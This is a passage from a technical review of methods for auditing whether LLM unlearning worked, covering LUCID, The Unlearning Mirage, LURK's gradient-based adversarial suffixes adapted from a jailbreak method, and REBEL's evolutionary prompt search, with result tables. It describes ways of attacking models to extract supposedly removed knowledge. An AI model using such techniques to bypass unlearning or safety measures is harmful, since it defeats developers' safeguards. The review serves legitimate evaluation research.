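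The reason is less clear. GPT-4 may have chosen prominent facts for the MUSE questions, and unlearning may suppress those first. Alternatively, many of LUCID's leaks may be answers that a model could give without having read the text, so unlearning would not remove them. A comparison with the reference model would help separate these explanations, but Jiang and colleagues did not include one.

The fall from 19 cases to 3 also understates how well MUSE detected the problem. Lee and colleagues averaged partial matches on its questions and reported a News score of 63.9 before unlearning and 50.2 after gradient ascent with KL regularization, compared with 33.1 for the reference model. From that comparison, they had already concluded that the method left too much knowledge behind.

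### Facts that the model should keep

Lee and colleagues had divided the BBC articles at random, so no article is in both the forget set and the retain set, but some facts are, because different articles often mention the same people and places. To see how much the overlap matters, Jiang and colleagues ran the News audit again without removing the shared facts, which raised the number of questions from 69,609 to 126,224.

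Removing the shared facts cut the number of apparent leaks by 71% to 73% under ROUGE and by 58% to 59% under entailment, depending on the unlearning method. Much of that reduction comes from asking 45% fewer questions, but the leak rate for gradient ascent with KL regularization also fell substantially. It dropped by about half under ROUGE, from 10.5% to 5.3%, and by about a quarter under entailment, from 41.4% to 31.1%.

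The rates fell because unlearned models do better on questions about shared facts. If the smaller question set is the larger one with those questions removed, this model gave the full answer to 16.9% of the questions about shared facts and 5.3% of the others. Unlearning should preserve the shared facts, since the retain set still supports them. An audit that counted answers about them as leaks would wrongly penalize the developer.

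In Jiang and colleagues' results, shared facts raise the scores for remembered knowledge, which makes unlearning look less effective. This contradicts their statement that ignoring the overlap can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

A more controlled experiment shows how badly shared facts can distort an audit. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 of its own. A reference model trained on every document except the forget set scored 98.3 out of 100 on questions about the shared professors and 5.2 on questions about the 12 professors found only in the forget set. An auditor who included the shared professors would wrongly conclude that this model had retained much of the forget set, though it was never trained on that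 document.

Shared facts are still useful for checking whether unlearning damaged knowledge the model should keep. All nine methods that Jeung and colleagues tested lowered the score on shared professors, to between 33.5 and 74.0. LUCID discards the questions that would reveal such damage, and Jiang and colleagues leave tests of retained knowledge to future work.

The removal step also depends on exact matches. If the garden's director is "Dr Ilves" in a retained article but "Marta Ilves" in the deleted text, the triples won't match, and a fact the model should keep stays in the audit. *KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes automatically extracted graphs as "of questionable quality" and offers a tool that groups related entities, which might catch some of these cases. Exact matching can also remove too much, such as when two people share a name. Jiang and colleagues recognise that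 identical-looking triples can differ in meaning and call the step an approximation.

Comparing words would be a poor substitute for comparing triples, because texts on related subjects share vocabulary whether or not they state the same facts. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) measured the overlap between the biology texts in WMDP's forget and retain sets and found average scores of 20.8% for single tokens and 5.5% for pairs. Unrelated subjects can also share words. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), the topic to forget is the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and one of the questions to retain is about the depth of the Challenger Deep, part of an ocean trench.

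Some questions involve both knowledge the model should forget and knowledge it should keep. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, give the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. This is an ordinary medical question, but it concerns a toxin that could also serve as a weapon. Comparing triples cannot determine whether a model should answer it, so whoever defines the forget set has to decide.

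### Errors and gaps in the graph

Jiang and colleagues checked LUCID's output by hand for 100 random passages from each collection. The extracted triples were accurate 76% of the time for News and 61% for Books, where the prose is harder to reduce to simple relations. A wrong triple doesn't always lead to a bad question, because DeepSeek-V3 is also given the passage. Nearly all the questions were clear, and 91% of the answers for News and 84% for Books agreed with the source.

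If those rates hold throughout, about 6,300 News questions and 17,900 Books questions have a wrong reference answer. A model that remembers the text correctly will usually fail to match a wrong answer, so these errors mostly hide leaks.

The hand check measured how many extracted triples were right, but not how many facts the extraction model missed. The model, REBEL, is unrelated to the 2026 search method of the same name. It turns a sentence into triples such as (This Must Be the Place, performer, Talking Heads). Huguet Cabot and Navigli (2021) trained it on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. For the main version, they kept only the 220 most common relations, and only cases where both entities appear in the same sentence.

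Encyclopedic relations suit some texts better than others. One of MUSE's sample questions asks what Harry Potter's Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the answer is that there is more in the frying pan. A list of relations like "performer" probably can't express that fact. MUSE therefore covers some facts missing from LUCID's graph, and "every fact" in LUCID means every fact that the extraction model found.

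Researchers could estimate the share of facts that LUCID misses by running it on a text for which they have a full list of facts. *Confess What You Know* (2026) used a similar test for methods that build a forget set without access to the original data. It treated the 400 TOFU questions and answers about 20 authors as the complete list and measured what fraction each method recovered.

The questions can also test facts that the model learned elsewhere. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write the MUSE questions, they told it to avoid any that could be answered from common knowledge. Jiang and colleagues required only that the passage contain the answer. One of their examples of retained knowledge is that the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland in 1472, which the Llama-2 model could easily have learned before it was trained on any of the collection's BBC articles. Removing shared facts doesn't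 reliably solve this, because the retain graph covers only the retained articles, not the rest of the model's training data.

LUCID also doesn't check whether the original model knew each fact. Before unlearning, the News model answered only 6.7% of the questions correctly by ROUGE and 33.9% by entailment. On either measure, at least 46,000 of the 69,609 questions ask about something the model couldn't state. An auditor who filtered these out first, as Dahal and colleagues did with their own probes, would drop about two-thirds of the questions.

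## The Unlearning Mirage: questions built from what the model knew before

An auditor can avoid asking about facts the model never knew by collecting the facts from the model itself. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) question the original model about a person before unlearning, arrange its answers in a knowledge graph, and use the graph to write questions for the unlearned model. Unlike LUCID, this method doesn't require the deleted text, only the original model and the name of the person to be forgotten.

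### From one name to a graph

The paper's running example is a request to forget the novelist Stephen King. The auditor asks the original model about King from several angles, such as his biography, his place in his field and lesser-known details. A language model then breaks each answer into fact triples. In the paper's illustration, the answer that King is an author from Maine, best known for writing *The Shining*, becomes (Stephen King, is, an author), (Stephen King, lives in, Maine) and (Stephen King, wrote, The Shining). The second triple misstates the answer, since someone from Maine may live elsewhere.

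The auditor then asks about each new entity. Asking about *The Shining* adds its main character, Jack Torrance, and its year of publication, 1977. The search is breadth-first, so it covers everything one link away from King before moving on to entities two links away. Without a limit, the graph would soon become unmanageable. If King led to 58 entities and each of those led to 58 more, the second round would add over 3,300.

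Shah and colleagues therefore shrink each round by a decay factor, $\alpha$. If the first round yields $b_0$ entities, the next keeps $b_0\alpha$, the one after that $b_0\alpha^2$, and so on. After $d$ further rounds the total is

$$N = b_0\,\frac{1-\alpha^{d+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the paper reports averages of 57.6, 103.7 and 140.5 entities for each person in RWKU, the question set about famous people. The formula gives exactly these numbers for $b_0 = 57.6$ and $d = 0, 1, 2$, although the paper labels them depths 1 to 3. This match suggests that almost every graph grew to its limit, or that the later averages came from the formula. The total cannot exceed $b_0/(1-\alpha)$, which is 288 entities here, however many rounds the auditor runs, so many of the facts further from King will never enter the graph.

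Two clean-up steps keep the graph usable. The original model rates how relevant each triple is to King, and the auditor drops generic entities such as "books". The auditor also merges similar names that refer to the same thing, so "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King" become one entity with two aliases. The relevance ratings partly determine what "forgetting King" covers, and a developer or regulator might prefer to decide that themselves.

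### Questions with one, two and three steps

A one-step question uses a single link in the graph, such as who wrote *The Shining*. A two-step question replaces the title with a description that the model has to work out first, such as who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. A third step can describe Torrance as the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel, or ask for the name of the author's wife. In the latter case, the answer is Tabitha King, and the forgotten author is an intermediate step.

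*Breaking Chains* (2024) had already tested unlearning with chains of facts and found that models can often still answer questions that depend on an unlearned link. Shah and colleagues added a way to generate such questions automatically for any person the model can describe.

The Unlearning Mirage kept a question only if the original model answered it correctly, meaning that the answer agreed with a graph built from the same model's answers. It didn't check the facts against an outside source, so a mistake that the original model makes consistently could become a reference answer. The filter also doesn't catch questions that give too much away. One of the paper's one-step examples asks for the author known as the "King of Horror", a nickname that contains the surname the model should have forgotten.

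### More steps, more leaks

The main experiment applied 12 unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Six of them combine one of three methods (gradient ascent, NPO, or training the model to prefer "I don't know") with one of two kinds of training that protect retained knowledge. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly for the methods without that protection. ULD trains an assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its predictions from those of the main model. The in-context method leaves the weights unchanged and tells the model in its prompt that it no longer knows the person.

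| Method | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| In-context instruction | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 |
| Preference for "I don't know" | 22.1 | 30.9 | 34.6 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of all 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |

Accuracy rose with each added step for all 12 methods. The original model did worse on three-step questions, so the rise is even steeper relative to its scores. The unlearned models kept about 20% of its accuracy on one-step questions, 28% on two-step questions and 40% on three-step questions. Shah and colleagues saw the same rise with two other models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2.

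The Unlearning Mirage also replaced the intermediate entities in two-step questions with aliases. This raised average accuracy only slightly, from 27.0% to 29.4%, but accuracy rose for every method. Asking the models to work through the questions step by step made almost no difference, with average accuracy at 26.9%.

The original model's scores are puzzling, because it should score 100% if the filter kept only questions the model answered correctly. Its answers may have varied between runs, but they would have to vary a lot to produce its three-step score of 84.1%. The sample is also very small. Each result averages three runs, and each run unlearned two people (1% of RWKU's 200), so the whole table covers at most six people.

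### Why a longer question might work better

Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the route a model uses to answer direct questions. They used PatchScopes, a tool that translates a model's activations into words, to see where in the network the name "Stephen King" appears. For the direct question, it appeared in the middle layers. For the two-step question, *The Shining* appeared in the early layers and King only later. After unlearning, the direct route failed, but the two-step route still worked.

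"The Unlearning Mirage" calls this a "candidate explanation" and leaves a quantitative test to others. Its analysis follows a single example, chosen because unlearning had worked on the direct question and failed on the longer one. The example shows how such a failure can happen, but not how often this mechanism is the reason.

The paper's averages suggest another possible explanation. Suppose a model answers the Jack Torrance question by first recalling the book and then recalling who wrote it. On average, the unlearned models still correctly answered 61.7% of questions about facts one link away from the forgotten ones, and 20.1% of the one-step questions. If the two recalls were independent, about 12% of two-step answers would be right, but the actual figure was 27.0%. This is a rough comparison, because the questions differ, but it suggests that many models don't need to recall the forgotten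 fact. They may have learned a direct association between Jack Torrance and Stephen King from the many texts that mention both, in which case the two-step question is really a one-step question about a different fact.

The choice of questions could also contribute. Shah and colleagues sampled questions of each length separately, and a long question passes the filter only if the original model can follow every link. The three-step questions that pass may therefore be about especially famous books and characters, which could be harder to unlearn. A fairer comparison would use one-, two- and three-step questions that ask for the same final fact.

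### Overlap with existing benchmarks

To measure coverage, Shah and colleagues checked how many questions from existing benchmarks their graphs could reproduce. GPT-4o-mini extracted the entity and relation from each benchmark question, and they looked for a matching triple in the graphs. They found matches for 78.1% of RWKU's questions and 65.9% of TOFU's. A partial match was enough, so if TOFU asks what books Hina Ameen has written, a triple with one of her titles counts.

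This measure uses the benchmark as its reference, unlike the coverage that Jiang and colleagues measured for MUSE, so it can't show how much of the model's knowledge lies outside both the benchmark and the graph. The original model had trained on all of the TOFU questions, yet open-ended questioning recovered only two-thirds of their content. Some TOFU questions have long answers about themes and influences that don't fit easily into a triple, which may explain part of the shortfall.

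The new scores also rank the unlearning methods much as the old benchmarks do. For forgetting, the rank correlation was 0.87 with RWKU and −0.79 with TOFU, which is negative only because a high TOFU score means good forgetting. For retained knowledge, the correlations were 0.75 with RWKU and 0.58 with TOFU. This agreement is reassuring for comparing methods, but it also means that the longer questions didn't greatly change which methods looked best.

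The new questions also didn't reveal more remaining knowledge than RWKU overall. The 12 methods averaged 38.3 on RWKU's forget-set questions, which include adversarial prompts, and 27.0 on the new questions. The original model scored 77.3 on RWKU and 93.3 on the new questions, so the unlearned models kept about half of the original score on RWKU and less than a third on the new questions. The two scales aren't strictly comparable. Still, the evidence that multi-step questions find more remaining knowledge comes from comparing them with one-step questions from the same graph, and doesn't extend to every existing test.

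The method is a poor fit for MUSE, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. A model in MUSE must forget the Harry Potter books but keep what a fan wiki says about them, and an answer about Hogwarts doesn't show whether it came from the books or the wiki. The method suits requests to forget a person or subject better than requests to forget a particular document.

### Other ways to reason toward a fact

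Chains are only one way to reach a fact indirectly. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions with six logical structures, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. A chain question might ask which continent a man's country of citizenship is on, without naming the country. A shared-feature question asks what the owls Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common. The other four types require applying a general rule to a particular case, recognizing something by another name, ruling out all but one possibility, or reasoning backward from something that didn't happen.

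GPT-4o wrote the questions with instructions not to mention the linking entity. A second language model then broke each question back into single facts to check that the chain was intact, and a third checked that each question had only one right answer. The method from Shah and colleagues would benefit from similar checks.

Qian and colleagues measured forgetting as the percentage fall in accuracy relative to the original model. A score of 100 means the unlearned model got every question wrong, and 0 means its accuracy didn't change. These are the results on Llama 3.1 8B for four of their six unlearning methods.

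| Question type | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 | 22.0 |
| Chain | 82.8 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 33.0 |
| Rule applied to a case | 76.7 | 63.0 | 52.7 | 6.8 |
| Another name | 69.1 | 59.9 | 39.8 | 81.6 |
| Shared feature | 74.7 | 44.3 | 69.4 | 87.9 |
| Elimination | 33.3 | 31.4 | 34.9 | 81.3 |
| Backward reasoning | 88.6 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 10.6 |

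The chain results don't fit well with those of Shah and colleagues. Across six methods and three models, chain questions showed less forgetting than direct questions in 10 of 18 cases and more in the other eight. Task vectors leaked far more on longer questions in the earlier study, but here they leaked slightly less on chains with all three models. Adding steps doesn't reliably expose more knowledge, though the two studies built their chains differently, and Qian and colleagues often put the forgotten fact in the middle.

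Elimination questions exposed much more retained knowledge than direct ones after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors. This held for all three models, except that gradient ascent scored the same on both question types with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. With NPO on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the forgetting score fell from 28.4 on direct questions to 4.7 on elimination questions. RMU showed the opposite pattern on Llama, where it appeared to forget far more when tested with elimination questions. An auditor's conclusion about which method forgets best could therefore depend on which question type they used.

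Some of these scores probably measure logic more than memory. In one backward-reasoning example, the model is told that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person won't learn it, and has to work out what follows. Someone who has never heard of Dumbledore could still conclude that this person isn't his student. If many of the questions are like this, we should expect low forgetting scores, and gradient ascent's 88.6 may mean that the model has become worse at reasoning. Attention shifting, another of the six methods, scored −43.9 on these questions because the model's accuracy rose after unlearning, which forgetting facts can't explain.

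Qian and colleagues also retried questions that the unlearned models had failed, sampling five answers at random instead of taking the most likely one. For Llama unlearned with gradient ascent, at least one answer was right for 42.4% of direct questions and 56.3% of multi-step ones. Multi-step questions had the higher recovery rate in 14 of the 18 cases. Five attempts allow more lucky guesses than one, and there was no reference model to show how many.

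### What the original model doesn't mention

A graph built from a model's answers can contain only facts that appear in those answers. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much such a graph misses. They were looking for facts from which someone could deduce a forgotten one. For example, if a model forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retains the fact that Arthur is the father of both, the sibling relationship is easy to deduce.

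For each of two models, they chose 100 known facts about Harry Potter and built a reference graph from the novels in which every fact had at least one supporting path. Searching the models' answers alone found a path for 76% of the facts with Gemma 4 and 91% with Qwen3.5. When they also decoded entities from the models' internal activations, the figures rose to 93% and 96%. The chosen facts had the most supporting paths in the reference graph, so a search would probably do worse on ordinary ones. An auditor with black-box access couldn't use the activations, but could ask again in different words.

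Asking again would help because the answers vary from run to run. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) used a similar method to build graphs with GPT-4.1-mini, running it ten times on ancient Babylon with identical settings and randomness set to zero. Each run found about 1,670 entities, but any two runs shared, on average, only a third of their combined entities. One run produced 14 facts about King Hammurabi and another 40. Some of the differences were only in spelling or wording, and 58% of entities had a very close match in the other run.

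Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping only what recurs across several runs, which raised the share of close matches to 75%. That makes sense for describing a model's core knowledge, but in an audit it would discard the facts that are hardest to elicit. It would be better to combine all the runs and use the filter to remove facts that the original model can't confirm.

Results are least repeatable for obscure subjects. In the Babylon graphs, the overlap between runs was 51% for the most popular quarter of entities but only 22% for those missing from Wikidata. Shah and colleagues expect the same difficulty with expert knowledge of the kind in WMDP, because models tend to describe it inconsistently. This could also affect privacy requests, since many of the people who ask a company to remove their details will be much less famous than Stephen King, and a model may contain a home address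 but leave it out of its answer to a general question. Outside sources can fill some of these gaps, as in the probes that Dahal and colleagues built from Wikidata, but they are unlikely to include private details.

An auditor also needs access to the original model, which a developer may have withdrawn because of the knowledge it contained. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) instead searches the unlearned model for related facts. It takes candidate facts from YAGO3-10, a public knowledge base, and uses the model's output probabilities to decide which ones the model has retained. A judge model then rates from 0 to 5 how strongly those facts support the one that was meant to be forgotten. In most settings, counting the related facts lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20%. The search doesn't depend on the original model, though the paper still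 used that model to choose the targets and calculate the scores.

Such a search measures something slightly different, because the judge does the reasoning. In one case, a model was no longer confident that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It was still confident that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the first fact from the other two. That is a reasonable guess, but an owner can hire different firms for different buildings. A reference model might support the same guess.

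Finally, the graph that Shah and colleagues build stays fixed during an audit. This lets them put the same questions to all 12 methods, but the unlearned model's replies can't influence later questions. If a model answered the Jack Torrance question with "the man who also wrote *Carrie*", the audit would mark it wrong without asking a follow-up question that might have produced King's name.

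## REBEL: prompts improved by evolutionary search

An adaptive search uses the unlearned model's replies to choose follow-up questions. LURK (Latent UnleaRned Knowledge), an early automated search of this kind, leaves the question unchanged and looks for a string to add to the end, called a suffix, that gets the model to reveal supposedly unlearned knowledge. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025) tests LURK on models that were supposed to have unlearned the Harry Potter books.

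### How LURK finds a suffix

LURK adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that other researchers developed to make chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. The auditor first picks the opening words of a cooperative reply. For the question "Who is Harry Potter?", these words introduce a famous wizard and begin a sentence about Harry. LURK then searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to start its reply that way, which means minimizing

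$$L(\text{suffix}) = -\log P(\text{opening words} \mid \text{question} + \text{suffix})$$

In each round, the model's gradients indicate which tokens might work better at each position in the suffix. LURK tries 24 of these single-token changes and keeps the best. The resulting suffix can look like gibberish to a person.

After each round, the unlearned model writes a full reply and GPT-4o mini checks it for Harry Potter names or terms that weren't in the question. The search ends when GPT-4o mini finds one, or after 200 rounds. A stronger model, o3-mini, then checks any finding. This two-stage check made no mistakes on 50 test questions, whereas about a quarter of the leaks GPT-4o mini reported on its own were false alarms. A false alarm also ends the search, so LURK may sometimes stop before it reaches a real leak.

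LURK works without a list of right answers, but it needs the model's weights to calculate gradients, so it isn't a black-box method.

To and Le used about 250 prompts, most of them unfinished stories for the model to complete. For models unlearned with WHP or task vectors, the table shows the share of prompts that produced at least one new Harry Potter reference.

| Method and model | Before LURK | After LURK | Original model, no suffix |
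|---|---|---|---|
| WHP, Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 8.4% | 32.7% |
| WHP, Llama 2 13B | 15.5% | 53.4% | 69.7% |
| WHP, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7% | 67.3% | 54.6% |
| Task vectors, Llama 2 13B | 29.1% | 79.7% | 69.7% |
| Task vectors, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 84.9% | 54.6% |

In three of the five rows, the unlearned model with a suffix mentioned Harry Potter more often than the original model did without one, but the comparison isn't fair because LURK gets up to 200 attempts and steers the model toward a magical theme. To and Le didn't report a search on the original models or on a model that had never read the books, so it's hard to tell how much of each increase reflects residual knowledge.

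The rates also include replies that are incorrect. In one reply, the WHP model called all four balls in a game of Quidditch "Quaffles", when only one of them has that name. The word wasn't in the prompt, so the model had clearly retained some of the vocabulary.

### How REBEL searches

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model instead of gradients to rewrite prompts in ordinary language. For open questions such as those in TOFU, REBEL needs only the text of the unlearned model's replies.

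The search begins with a question from the forget set. If the unlearned model's reply doesn't leak the answer, a proposing model writes many new versions of the question, and the unlearned model answers each one. A judge model gives every reply a leak score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no verdict on whether it leaks the answer. If none does, REBEL keeps the highest-scoring prompts and the proposing model rewrites each of them. The search ends when a reply leaks the answer or after five rounds.

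The method is called evolutionary because prompts change at random and the best ones survive to produce the next generation. However, the published algorithm selects only from the new versions. REBEL therefore drops even its best prompt after one round, and if every rewrite scores worse, the next round starts from weaker prompts.

For a forget set of $n$ questions with hidden answers $a_i$, the aim is to find prompts $\hat q_i$ that maximize

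$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid \hat q_i)}\big[\ell(y, a_i)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the unlearned model, $y$ is one of its possible replies and $\ell$ is the judge's score. The formula averages over all the replies a prompt might receive, but REBEL samples only one. A prompt that worked once might fail the next time, so an auditor who wants to show a developer that a leak is repeatable should send the prompt several more times.

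The proposing model sees the original question, the hidden answer, the prompt it has to improve and that prompt's score. The score determines how much the model should change the prompt.

| Score of the current prompt | Instruction to the proposing model |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | Abandon the approach and try a very different one |
| Above 0.3 and up to 0.8 | Keep the main idea but rephrase and develop it |
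| Above 0.8 | Make only small changes to the wording or format |

Partial scores are useful because a plain "yes" or "no" wouldn't show which failures came close.

In one of the paper's examples, the forgotten fact is that Behrouz Rohani, an invented author, specializes in the Star Wars genre. A model trained to say "I don't know" said it wasn't sure it could answer the original question. REBEL found a flowery rewording that asked about the "universe" of his writing, and the model answered Star Wars. Because the proposing model is given the hidden answer, its prompts can contain hints like "universe", which makes some leaks weaker evidence of residual knowledge. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) later introduced a text-only search for the forgotten questions themselves that works without the forget set.

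### Up to 4,220 prompts for each fact

The published schedule fixes how many prompts REBEL keeps after each round and how many times it rewrites each one.

| Round | Prompts to rewrite | Rewrites of each | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 12 | 50 | 600 |
| 4 | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 200 |

The maximum for one fact is therefore

$$1500 + (80 \times 20) + (50 \times 12) + (40 \times 8) + (40 \times 5) = 4220$$

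plus the original question. The search stops at the first leak, so a fact that the model gives up easily may need only a few prompts. A fact that never leaks uses the whole budget, which means that the models that have forgotten most are also the most expensive to audit.

### Results on TOFU

Rybak and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was both the proposing model and the judge. For comparison, they sent one fixed prompt up to 1,000 times and counted a leak if any reply revealed the answer. AltPO, one of the seven methods, trains the model to prefer a plausible false answer to the true one.

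| Unlearning method | Original question | 1,000 samples | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.00% | 45.25% | 60.00% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| AltPO | 1.50% | 13.25% | 30.00% |
| Preference for "I don't know" | 0.00% | 4.75% | 22.00% |
| Ordinary training on "I don't know" | 0.50% | 3.25% | 22.00% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.50% |
| GradDiff | 0.00% | 1.75% | 8.25% |

REBEL had the highest attack success rate against every method. The model trained to prefer "I don't know" had looked perfect on the original questions, but REBEL found leaks for 88 of the 400 facts.

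The rates for the original questions are probably too low, though, because the judge is instructed to count only the exact answer or a very close paraphrase. When Rybak and colleagues asked a SimNPO model where Hina Ameen grew up and how that might have influenced her writing, it correctly answered Karachi. The judge scored this reply at 0.20 and didn't count it as a leak, apparently because the reference answer also mentions the landscape and geology. Some of REBEL's gains may therefore come from drawing out more detail about a fact the model had already revealed.

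The judge can also make the opposite mistake. One TOFU reference answer is that there's no public information on whether the author Moshe Ben-David is working on a new book. The unlearned model made up a title for his next book, and the judge counted this as a leak. An auditor should remove questions like this before starting, because a refusal would match the reference answer better than a leak would.

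### How much does repeated sampling explain?

The 1,000-sample comparison is based on Leak@k, a measure from Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*. It estimates the highest leak score an auditor can expect from $k$ replies to the same question. If each reply either leaks or doesn't, and $c$ out of $n$ sampled replies leak, the estimate is

$$\text{Leak@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

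If one reply out of 200 leaks, the estimated chance of at least one leak in 128 replies is 64%. A leak that almost never appears in a single test therefore becomes likely after repeated tries.

Rybak and colleagues gave REBEL a budget more than four times as large as the 1,000 samples, which affects the comparison most for SimNPO. Going from 500 to 1,000 samples raised SimNPO's rate from 41.25% to 45.25%. Matching REBEL's maximum budget would take about two more doublings. If each added another four points, sampling would reach roughly 53%, reducing REBEL's lead from 15 points to about seven. For the model trained to prefer "I don't know", the last doubling added only a quarter of a point, so extra samples would barely narrow the gap between 4.75% and 22%, and rewording seems to matter far more than luck.

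Repeated sampling also produces more lucky guesses. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a TOFU reference model and scored its replies with an entailment model. The score rose from 0.17 with one sample to 0.62 with 128, while the score for NPO rose from 0.21 to 0.75. Rybak and colleagues used a stricter judge, which should reduce the problem, but they didn't run REBEL on a reference model, so the number of lucky guesses among the leaks they found is unknown.

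### Wide and deep search

Within its budget, a search can try many rewrites per round for a few rounds (a wide search) or fewer rewrites per round for many rounds (a deep search). Rybak and colleagues compared three schedules using a SimNPO model and 200 TOFU facts.

| Schedule | Facts leaked | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 47.5% | Good coverage but expensive |
| Balanced | 42.0% | Most efficient |
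| Deep | 51.0% | Highest rate, but the extra time wasn't worthwhile |

REBEL found that most leaks appeared in the early rounds, with diminishing returns in later ones. Its main experiments therefore use nearly three-quarters of their prompts in the first two rounds.

This combination has some logic to it. If the judge scores every reply zero, the scores don't show which prompt to keep, so the proposing model can only try more ideas. Once a reply reveals part of the answer, rewriting that prompt makes more sense than starting again.

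The comparison can't show which schedule works best for a given amount of compute, because the schedules used different amounts. The difference between the wide and deep searches is also only seven facts, which could easily be due to chance.

It's unclear how much the evolutionary part of REBEL contributes. All 1,500 prompts in the first round are direct rewrites of the original question, made before any selection. If most of the leaks come from this round, an auditor could get much of the benefit by writing a very large set of rewordings in advance. A useful comparison would be 4,220 rewrites of the original question with no selection.

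Rybak and colleagues offer some evidence that selection helps. In a separate run that continued after each success, the cumulative number of prompts scoring at least 0.9 kept growing from round to round. But a cumulative total can't fall, so the share of each round's new prompts that reached that score would have been more informative. The deep search's 51% is better evidence, because that search found the most leaks with relatively few rewrites per round.

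### Results on WMDP

Rybak and colleagues also ran REBEL on 100 of WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, using 8-billion-parameter Llama models unlearned with six methods. This version requires access to the output probabilities, because the score is the right option's share of the four options' total probability rather than a judge's score. The search succeeds when the right option becomes the most likely of the four.

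On average, the models chose the right option for 26% of the original questions, about the same as random guessing. Repeated sampling raised the average to 45% and REBEL raised it to 62%, with individual methods ranging from 31% to 93%. These figures aren't comparable with the TOFU results, because random guessing alone gives a one-in-four chance of a right answer before the search begins.

### Why NPO and SimNPO changed places

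NPO leaked less than SimNPO on TOFU but much more on WMDP.

| Test | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, original question | 4.75% | 2.00% |
| TOFU, 10 samples | 7.25% | 18.50% |
| TOFU, REBEL | 36.25% | 60.00% |
| WMDP, original question | 25% | 22% |
| WMDP, 1,000 samples | 44% | 26% |
| WMDP, REBEL | 60% | 33% |

Both gaps under REBEL are too large to come from the choice of questions alone. Rybak and colleagues point out that standard measures showed little sign of them. On WMDP, models unlearned with the two methods had nearly equal accuracy and relearned the material at similar speeds when retrained on a little of it. On TOFU, their ROUGE scores were also close.

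One standard measure, the average probability of the reference answer, was misleading. On TOFU it was 0.29 for NPO and 0.06 for SimNPO, which made SimNPO look much better. This fits Kim and colleagues' suggestion that such methods suppress the wording of an answer more than the fact itself. The two methods' order on TOFU had already reversed after ten samples, so an auditor could have noticed the problem without an evolutionary search.

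It's harder to say why SimNPO did so much better on WMDP. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Simplicity Prevails* to improve on NPO, which they argue focuses too much on facts the model had barely learned and too little on those it had memorized well. That could explain the WMDP result. But SimNPO leaked more on TOFU, where it should also have had an advantage because the models had trained directly on every answer.

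The format of the questions may be part of the reason. On WMDP, SimNPO's score rose only from 22% to 26% over 1,000 samples, about what you would expect from a model that always picks the same letter. Rewording the questions would have little effect on such a model, whether or not it had retained the knowledge. Free-text versions of the same questions would help test this.

The models also differed in size between the two benchmarks, and each method had only one unlearned model per benchmark. Results for the same method can vary a lot between models. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested NPO on WMDP with a different 7-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy stayed at 26% however many samples they took. When they added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. The accuracy of the NPO model that Rybak and colleagues used rose from 25% to 44% with repeated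 sampling. The reversal may therefore reflect these particular models more than NPO and SimNPO in general.

A later experiment supports this more cautious view. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied four unlearning methods to the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and ran a search based on REBEL on 40 TOFU facts. They used eight styles of prompt, such as role-play and multiple choice, and measured the share of responses that leaked a fact rather than the share of facts that leaked. The rates were 72.8% for NPO and 74.7% for SimNPO, so the large gap between these two methods had almost disappeared. The rate was 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the original model.

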